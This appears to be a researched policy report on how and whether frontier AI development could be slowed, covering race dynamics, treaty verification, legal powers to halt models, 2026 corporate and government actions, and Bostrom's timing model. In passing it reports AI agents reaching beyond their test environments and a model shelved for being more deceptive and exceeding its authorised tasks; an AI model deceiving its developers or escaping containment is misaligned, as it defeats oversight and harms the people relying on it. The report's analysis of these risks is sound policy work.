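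Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should defer to the group, for example by following a majority vote. That could work among developers who share aims, but a developer that only wants to win has no reason to defer. The curse can also prolong inaction when anyone can block a decision. If ten countries had to agree unanimously to end a pause, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting, there would be about a 40% chance that they prolonged it by mistake.

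### How much time a lead can buy

If rivals won't slow down, a developer can still use up its lead, which is how many months of progress it is ahead of the next developer. Suppose the lead is *L* months and the leader drops to a fraction *s* of its rival's speed. The rival gains 1 − *s* months of progress on it every month, so it catches up after

*t* = *L* / (1 − *s*)

By then the leader has made *s* × *t* months of progress. At full speed, assuming that this equals the rival's speed, it would have made *t*. The time gained is therefore

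*t* − *s* × *t* = (1 − *s*) × *L* / (1 − *s*) = *L*

So the leader gains *L* months whatever *s* is. With a lead of six months:

| Leader's speed | Rival catches up after | Leader's progress by then | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 months | None | 6 months |
| Half the rival's | 12 months | 6 months' worth | 6 months |
| 90% of the rival's | 60 months | 54 months' worth | 6 months |

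In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead Chinese projects, according to Bauschard's (2026) summary in *The Race to What?*. If they slowed down more than that, the Chinese projects could pull ahead, which Amodei thinks would put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily.

In the same essay, Amodei writes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well. The American lead in AI research is probably shorter than that. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at a few months. If both are right, democracies can't gain the time Amodei wants without either a longer lead or China's cooperation.

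Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks even a two-year slowdown would be far too short. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international deal. In the group's model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and of AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If China didn't slow down as well, the United States might lose most of its lead.

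The formula assumes that the leader can't go faster than its rival. Parrack, who works at the research group Forethought, thinks the United States can. He estimates that it has nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of chips, so he estimates the American company could do research 1.9 times as fast. It could then slow to its rival's speed, 53% of its own maximum, and keep its lead indefinitely. Over two years, slowing down would gain it about 11 months.

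That estimate depends on how much faster research goes with extra chips, which is uncertain. Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and American companies didn't, or if export controls failed.

The formula also assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, makes that doubtful. *America First*, an essay that its author calls speculative, suggests that if foreign companies rely on the public capabilities of American models, a slowdown by American companies alone might also slow their rivals. But distillation also shortens the lead, and theft could end it at once. Parrack thinks that the United States can't rely on its lead until its companies can protect their models and methods from foreign governments.

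Bauschard objects to measuring a lead in months at all. One country might have the best model for mathematics while another has more AI in its factories, and neither fact shows who would win a war, which would also depend on building drones. He also points out that Amodei fears AI systems will escape human control, yet assumes they will obey the Chinese government.

A long lead, which Amodei's plan requires, can also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AI with general human-level abilities, they might act first by attacking Taiwan or disrupting the American effort.

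### A treaty and its inspectors

If both sides slow down equally, neither catches up, so the slowdown can last longer than the leader's head start. The most detailed draft of such a deal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model, and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. At a typical rate of use, 16 H100s would take about five years to carry out 10²⁴ operations.

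The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Without this ban, improved methods would allow training runs under the limit to produce increasingly capable models.

Inspectors could monitor the hardware fairly well. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, so a treaty body could count the chips as they leave. Satellites can photograph large data centres and their power lines and cooling equipment. On site, inspectors could check serial numbers and measure how much electricity the chips use.

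Telling what the chips are doing is much harder. Shavit (2023) proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that chips regularly save samples of the model they are training. A developer would then hand over a record of its training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of the run to check that the record was genuine. But governments and companies might fear that inspectors would leak their secrets. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to detect, because it consists largely of running a model over and over, which looks much like serving customers from the outside.

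Inspectors would have little chance of finding a better algorithm on a researcher's laptop, a stolen copy of a model, or a few thousand chips that a government hid before signing an agreement. To monitor research, they would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies. Amodei thinks the key to verifying any slowdown is embedded evaluators, independent assessors with employee-like access inside an AI company. But his plan begins with American companies and involves authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible".

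Inspectors don't have to catch every breach immediately. If a country six months ahead stops, and its rival works on in secret for four months before inspectors find out, the country can start again while still two months ahead. If the two were level to begin with, the cheat would be four months ahead. A lead therefore gives the leader some insurance against slow inspectors, but the country behind has none. (The insurance would also be worth much less if recursive self-improvement sped up the secret project.)

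Both sides might also learn from inspections how close the race is, and in Armstrong's model that kind of information increased the danger. A good inspection system would let a country confirm that its rival was keeping to the limits while revealing very little else.

MIRI concedes that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist. The Toda Peace Institute proposes that the United Nations start work on verification now, using arms-control methods designed for rivals with little trust in each other. Amodei rejects stopping altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That is a good argument against stopping alone, but it works against a treaty only if such states could cheat without getting caught in time. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is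 serious, and then negotiate. If China still insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind.

### Sabotage and chip controls

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a way to restrain rivals without an agreement. A state could sabotage a rival's AI project if it came close to producing AI that would let the rival dominate the world. The sabotage might begin with secret cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, at the extreme, extend to bombing data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would try to build such AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the major powers are already in this position. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone is worth 4 points and slowing down together 3, so a threat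 that reduced the payoff from racing alone by more than a point would turn the game into a stag hunt.

The threat works only if states know when to carry it out. A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but even developers may not know how close a training run is to superintelligence. A state might therefore act too late if it waited for clear proof, or start a war between nuclear powers if it acted on a guess. Bombing a data centre would also leave intact the methods and any copies of the model stored elsewhere. The threat might even encourage developers to spread their computers over many sites or put them underground.

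Export controls on chips slow the rival down directly. If they reduced China's speed by a third, American companies could also slow down by a third without losing any of their lead. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the most important factor the United States can control. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described two possible futures for 2028. In the better one, the United States closes loopholes in its chip rules and cracks down on distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. That lead would be about as long as the extra time Amodei wants. In the other, the loopholes stay open and Chinese companies nearly catch up.

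US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the best chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That week the US Commerce Department put new limits on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China has ordered few H200s while it tries to develop its own chips, which Bessent thinks are probably many years behind. The controls may be encouraging that effort, and if it succeeds, the United States will lose its influence over how fast China develops AI.

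Export controls can also make an agreement harder to reach. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that America's aggressive approach could start a conflict and undo progress towards a global framework for AI safety. Amodei wants to seek coordination with China, but his plan needs the export controls to stay. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will never accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. He would have the United States threaten to throttle China's progress, then give up the threat in exchange for a mutual deal.

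### Where the United States and China stand

When the heads of several US companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government agreed. Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's article on *Pacing the Frontier*. Beijing called the proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. The Chinese complaint is understandable, since Amodei calls a Chinese lead a grave danger in his essay and asks democracies to coordinate among themselves without giving up their lead. China could reject that plan and still offer to slow down on equal terms, but it hasn't done so.

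Later that month President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. But the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese statement called it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

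Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report over the hotline. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

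During the visit, Xi said AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the talks also cover how to test advanced models before release but include no commitment to slow down.

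Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. Both countries can keep this agreement without slowing AI research at all. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

If the two countries are in a stag hunt, regular talks could help by giving each a better idea of what the other will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, talks would help only by changing what the leaders believe or what they stand to gain. The hotline might change their beliefs, because a government that keeps hearing about serious accidents may start to take the danger more seriously.

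Distillation is another source of friction. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models. Developers often use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing ones.

It is unclear how much Chinese progress depends on American models. *America First* proposes measuring what share of each foreign release comes from the American models' public capabilities. If the share is large, American companies could slow their Chinese rivals by releasing new capabilities later, without Beijing's agreement. If it is small, Chinese companies would keep advancing through their own research, and the American lead would shrink by nearly a month for every month of delay.

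## Who can delay a frontier model today, and how have they used that power?

The developer of a frontier model trains it, uses it inside the company, releases it to customers and then continues to sell access to it. Blocking the release keeps the model from the public, but the developer's researchers can still use it to build the next one. To delay an intelligence explosion, someone would have to stop training or internal use, and as of December 2026 hardly anyone outside the companies can do either.

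### Who can stop what

| | Training and internal use | Release and sale | Legal basis | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders and boards | Yes | Yes | Ordinary control of the company | Hours |
| Staff | Only by refusing to work in large numbers | Only by refusing to work in large numbers | Freedom to quit, whistleblower laws | Days |
| Investors | Only by withholding money or replacing directors | Only by withholding money or replacing directors | Votes and contracts | Usually months |
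| US executive | Only foreign nationals' access | Yes | Export controls, voluntary agreements | 90 minutes in June 2026 |
| US states | Only through a lawsuit | Only through a lawsuit | Reporting laws, general liability law | Weeks to years |
| European Commission | Doubtful | Yes, within the EU | AI Act | Probably months |
| Chinese state | Yes, in China | Yes, in China | Registration rules, political control of companies | Days |

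A company's leaders can cancel a training run in an afternoon without anyone else's permission. Company law rarely prevents this. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders who own at least 2% of such a company, or at least $2 million of its shares if it is listed, can sue the directors for getting that balance wrong.

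A board can also overrule or dismiss a chief executive. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a safety committee of its board could halt a release, even one that the company's own risk rules allowed. But a board's power depends on whether staff and investors accept its decisions. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Staff and investors together had defeated the board, but they have not used that power on anything like the same scale to slow a model down.

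Investors acting alone have less influence. At Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, the founders hold most of the votes. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, but if they cut it off, they would lose a very large customer and much of the value of their shares in the company.

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) writes that no American law written for AI lets anyone halt a model in operation. US officials have had to rely on export controls and voluntary agreements instead. They have much clearer powers over other industries. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after a second crash, before investigators had found the cause. It let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, on condition that airlines first made specified changes. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010,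 the Interior Department stopped deepwater drilling for six months. When a judge blocked the order, the department issued another with the same effect.

The Federal Trade Commission can order a company to delete a model it holds internally, though the process is slow. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition software it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. A frontier developer might face a similar order for deceiving its customers, but not merely for having a model that was too capable.

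American states have even less power to delay a model. Developers that break the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois face fines, but none of the three laws lets an official shut a model down. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would at least have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2026. It can restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026). The Commission could keep a new American model out of the EU, but it probably couldn't stop the developer from training it or using it internally, because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

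China's 2023 rules on generative AI have a similar gap. A company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion, but the rules exempt models that it doesn't offer to the public. The Chinese government can also intervene in other ways. In November 2020 regulators halted the finance company Ant Group's initial public offering, which would have been the largest ever, two days before trading was due to begin. The government could probably stop a Chinese company's training run too, but it doesn't have that power over American companies.

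Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. He found binding requirements about stopping an AI system in only seven, and he found nothing in the frontier companies' safety frameworks about halting a running model.

Legal authority would not always be enough either. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 reported cases of harm from AI, and in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Usually nobody had clear authority to intervene in cases of fraud, misinformation or biased decisions, and usually nobody had the technical means to intervene when the harm was physical or came from an AI agent.

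### A dropped promise and a forced withdrawal

In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Kaplan told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic had never announced a pause under the old policy, so the change didn't visibly speed anything up. But it ended one of the few promises by a leading company to stop training whatever its rivals did.

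In early June, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. It called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. A week later, the government used a different power to get a model off the market.

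Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that passed questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, citing national security and a demonstrated way round the filters. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

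Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government never published the directive or its legal basis. Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the bypass, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

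For 19 days the US government kept a frontier model from most of its users. This had much less effect on the pace of research, because the directive restricted access to two finished models and not the training of new ones. It did cover foreigners on Anthropic's staff, which must have disrupted some work.

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 the same month at the government's request, under protest, and released it on 9 July. In this case the government could rely only on voluntary agreements, the first of which OpenAI and Anthropic had made with its AI testing body in 2024. But officials had just shut down a rival's product, so OpenAI may not have felt very free to refuse.

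Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents had reached beyond their test environments. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* came out days after OpenAI's disclosure. Perez counted 1,293 signatories by mid-September.

Some of the people who signed could have slowed their own companies down, including Amodei and OpenAI's heads of research, Pachocki and Mark Chen. They turned to the government instead, arguing that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

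The statement didn't change the pace of AI by itself. The signatories didn't threaten to stop work if nobody listened, though the events at OpenAI in 2023 suggest that such a threat could have worked.

### A week of endorsements and a month of delays

Amodei's September essay went further than the employees had. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. He changed his mind because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and because he feared that in 6 to 12 months agents as unreliable as those in the summer's incidents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Elon Musk of xAI, Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay on 12 September, the day it came out.

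The endorsements committed the companies to very little. Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic promised to take only one of them alone, letting in embedded evaluators. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Evaluators can report what they find, but they can't stop a model. Amodei left limits on the rate of progress to the second step, in which companies in democratic countries would act together.

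He warned that some useful kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict their output, and a promise to hold back better models could look like such an agreement. The law is therefore an obstacle to a joint slowdown, but it doesn't prevent any company from slowing down by itself.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, which measure whether a model does what its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

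This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company refusing to sell a frontier model on safety grounds. The refusal delayed OpenAI's next flagship by a few weeks, until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, but the company's research continued as it developed the replacement. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to refuse, since few customers want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions.

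On 29 September, at the White House, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies should establish:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
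2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The first layer covers training, which no American law gives officials the power to stop. But the accord has no rules about the speed of research. A company could double its pace and still comply with all four layers, as long as it fixed any problems its auditors found. The accord is also not legally binding, and the companies agreed only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

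Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as complete and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". If the government shares Sacks's view, the accord may have done more to delay stricter rules than to delay any model.

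### The leaked bill

Meanwhile, Anthropic was showing a few congressional offices a draft of a federal AI safety law, which Politico published on 16 October. The 37-page draft never names Anthropic, and its pages are marked "Last edited 9/29/26", the day of the accord (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). The law would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and outside evaluators would have to assess the most powerful ones every 180 days.

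To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The court could then initially suspend the model for 45 days.

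Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. In June the Commerce Department needed neither a court nor proof of imminent harm. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

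Critics also compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both proposals would require outside evaluators and override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's draft would let the evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks, and would never let the Commerce Department set safety standards. But Hashim thinks the draft has better rules than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

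Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn the ideas in Amodei's September essay into law because they were so new. The damage thresholds came from California's existing laws. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, but thought the power to halt a model was substantial enough to need safeguards against abuse. He also promised to rewrite the language on state laws.

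Anthropic had good reason to worry about officials abusing the power to block models, because it had lost its best products for 19 days under an unpublished order. Mowshowitz also takes that danger seriously, but he would let officials take a model down first and let the company challenge them in court immediately afterwards. He argues that some AI accidents can't be undone, whereas a wrongly blocked model can go back on sale.

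It is also unclear how much of its present power the government would keep under the draft. Cimino said it wouldn't replace export controls or other national security powers, but Stanciuc reports that it bars any agency or official other than Commerce from suspending a model. A court might have to decide whether the two accounts are compatible.

### Anthropic delays a training run

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei disclosed the only training delay that a leading company announced in 2026. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly because it had decided that the model needed better alignment and better protection for its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it had to, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO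 reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and adopted its 14-day waiting period.

In the essay, Amodei asks for much more than was in the October draft. He now wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as releases, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and he wants companies that obey the law to still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Lifland expects officials to make contested judgements with the blocking power, but he supports it because he thinks trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work is worse.

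Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead, it has given up half its lead. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or 5–7% of the six weeks, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Both estimates could be right. The delay could weaken Anthropic's competitive position considerably while hardly changing when somebody builds a dangerous model. Anthropic's researchers can spend the six weeks testing new methods or improving existing models by reinforcement learning, and rivals carry on as before.

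Some readers doubted that the pause was a delay. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and was now using its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the public statement as cover, someone inside would expose it. An embedded evaluator could probably find out by comparing the company's original schedule with how it used its chips in December.

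### What the critics suspect

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, for example by adding costs that small competitors can't afford. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking heavy rules for others through "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A year later Hashim made nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic's business interests had made its draft bill too weak.

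The draft fits Hashim's charge better. It combined the compute threshold with a $500 million revenue test, which would probably have spared most start-ups, and it would have protected large developers from state laws and hasty officials. A general speed limit, by contrast, favors whichever company is ahead when it begins, which in late 2026 is probably Anthropic.

Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. The training delay is good evidence for his claim, since it hurts Anthropic but not its rivals. A company that only wanted to hold competitors back would have waited for a law that bound them too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

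The timing has also made people suspicious. Amodei published his first essay less than eight weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November. In February, Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. The second essay came out less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post feared a "fake out", because the six weeks would end around the time the new Congress took its seats.

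The timing is consistent with political calculation but is weak evidence of it. More than a thousand employees, many of them at rival companies, had already asked in July for a way to slow down. An essay that put Amodei at odds with the president was also a risky way to prepare for a share sale, since the administration had withdrawn his company's products from the market three months earlier.

A more fundamental criticism is that Anthropic shouldn't be in the race. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the promise Anthropic had dropped in February, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories included the computer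 scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people who want AI to develop faster. More than a thousand people signed within a week.

Amodei defends taking part in frontier AI development with what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few people do this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He says the effect is stronger if Anthropic leads the field, but concedes that it also works to some extent from behind and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

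Mowshowitz focuses on both concessions. He argues that Anthropic pulls other companies towards both safer practices and superintelligence, and that the practices are still far from adequate. He also argues that Anthropic could have much of its good influence without being in the lead.

RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's choice as a bet. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and 60% if another company does. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, staying in the race gives 70% overall, and dropping out gives 60%. But these figures leave out the acceleration that Amodei admits. If Anthropic's presence speeds everyone up enough to lower both chances by ten points, staying in also gives 60%, no better than dropping out. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, though Anthropic's case for building frontier models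 depends on it being small.

### Restraint under commercial pressure

On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, while *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and described how the company might come to be worth more than $2 trillion.

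Companies have shown some restraint despite commercial pressure. OpenAI held back a flagship model, and Anthropic postponed the training run its next flagship depends on. But both delays were short enough for the companies to remain competitive, and neither company announced that it was stopping research to make later models more capable.

Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic for the delay. Its shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before the second essay, but rose by about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Investors may value a careful company, or they may have concluded that the delay would cost Anthropic little. One morning's trading isn't enough to tell which, or to predict how they would react to a two-year delay.

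Companies may not show more voluntary restraint as the danger grows, because a more capable model can earn them more, and they lose more if a rival builds it first. A company's leaders are also nearly the only people who can stop its training runs, so the power to delay a singularity rests mostly with the people under the greatest pressure not to use it.

Amodei seems to accept this, since he is asking for a law. The waiting period he proposes for every frontier company is at least four times as long as the one he has imposed on his own. Part of the difference may come from caution about an untested rule, but it also roughly indicates how long the company thinks it can wait if its competitors don't.

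## If the date could be chosen, which date would be best?

Anthropic has delayed a training run by six weeks, Amodei wants an extra year or two, and Lifland thinks many years are necessary. Someone who could impose any of these delays on every developer would still have to work out how long it is worth waiting.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) treats the choice of date as a choice between risks. It compares building superintelligence to dangerous heart surgery and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. Someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, but a patient who declines surgery still has the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

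The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people alive now. On an impersonal view, people who might be born later also count, so extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive today. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for future work.

### The simplest case

Let *L₀* be the number of years that an average person can expect to live without superintelligence, and *L₁* the number with it. Suppose that launching superintelligence has a probability *p* of killing everyone immediately. Launching now then gives an average of (1 − *p*) × *L₁* years, which is better than never launching if

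*p* < 1 − *L₀*/*L₁*

Bostrom sets *L₀* at 40 years, roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. He sets *L₁* at 1,400 years by supposing that medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they live. The threshold is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

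The 97% figure is less alarming than it looks, because it comes from a comparison with never building superintelligence, which few people want. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for an indefinite global ban, seem to favour building it eventually.

### Waiting for a safer operation

Suppose that safety research reduces *p* by a fixed percentage every year. Let *r* be the continuous rate at which *p* falls, *m₀* the present death rate (1/40 a year) and *m₁* the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400).

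Waiting improves the chance of success by *rp* a year. Meanwhile a fraction *m₀* of people die each year, and each of them loses a 1 − *p* chance of a very long life. (The survivors also get to live through the wait, which offsets the loss by a small amount, *m₁*.) The best time to launch is when the gain no longer exceeds the loss:

*rp* = *m₀*(1 − *p*) − *m₁*, which gives *p* = (*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*)

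If the risk is already below this level, people now alive do best to launch at once. Otherwise they should wait until it falls to that level. A higher starting risk then means a longer wait, but doesn't change the risk they accept at launch.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk accepted at launch | Best delay from 5% risk | From 20% | From 50% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31 years |
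| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A reader who rebuilt the model found the mistake in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the formula confirms the correction.)

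The best delay is short when safety research is very fast, because most of the work is soon done, and often zero when it is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk. With a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, an average person would have the highest life expectancy by accepting that risk today. Delays of more than a decade make sense only if the risk starts out very high and safety research is neither very fast nor almost useless.

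### What an extra year is worth

So far every year of life has counted equally. Bostrom then discounts future years by 3% a year, which makes the distant centuries of a long life almost worthless. By his formulas, 40 expected years are worth about 18 undiscounted years, and 1,400 are worth about 33. The gain from a longer life is much smaller, so people should accept less risk to get it.

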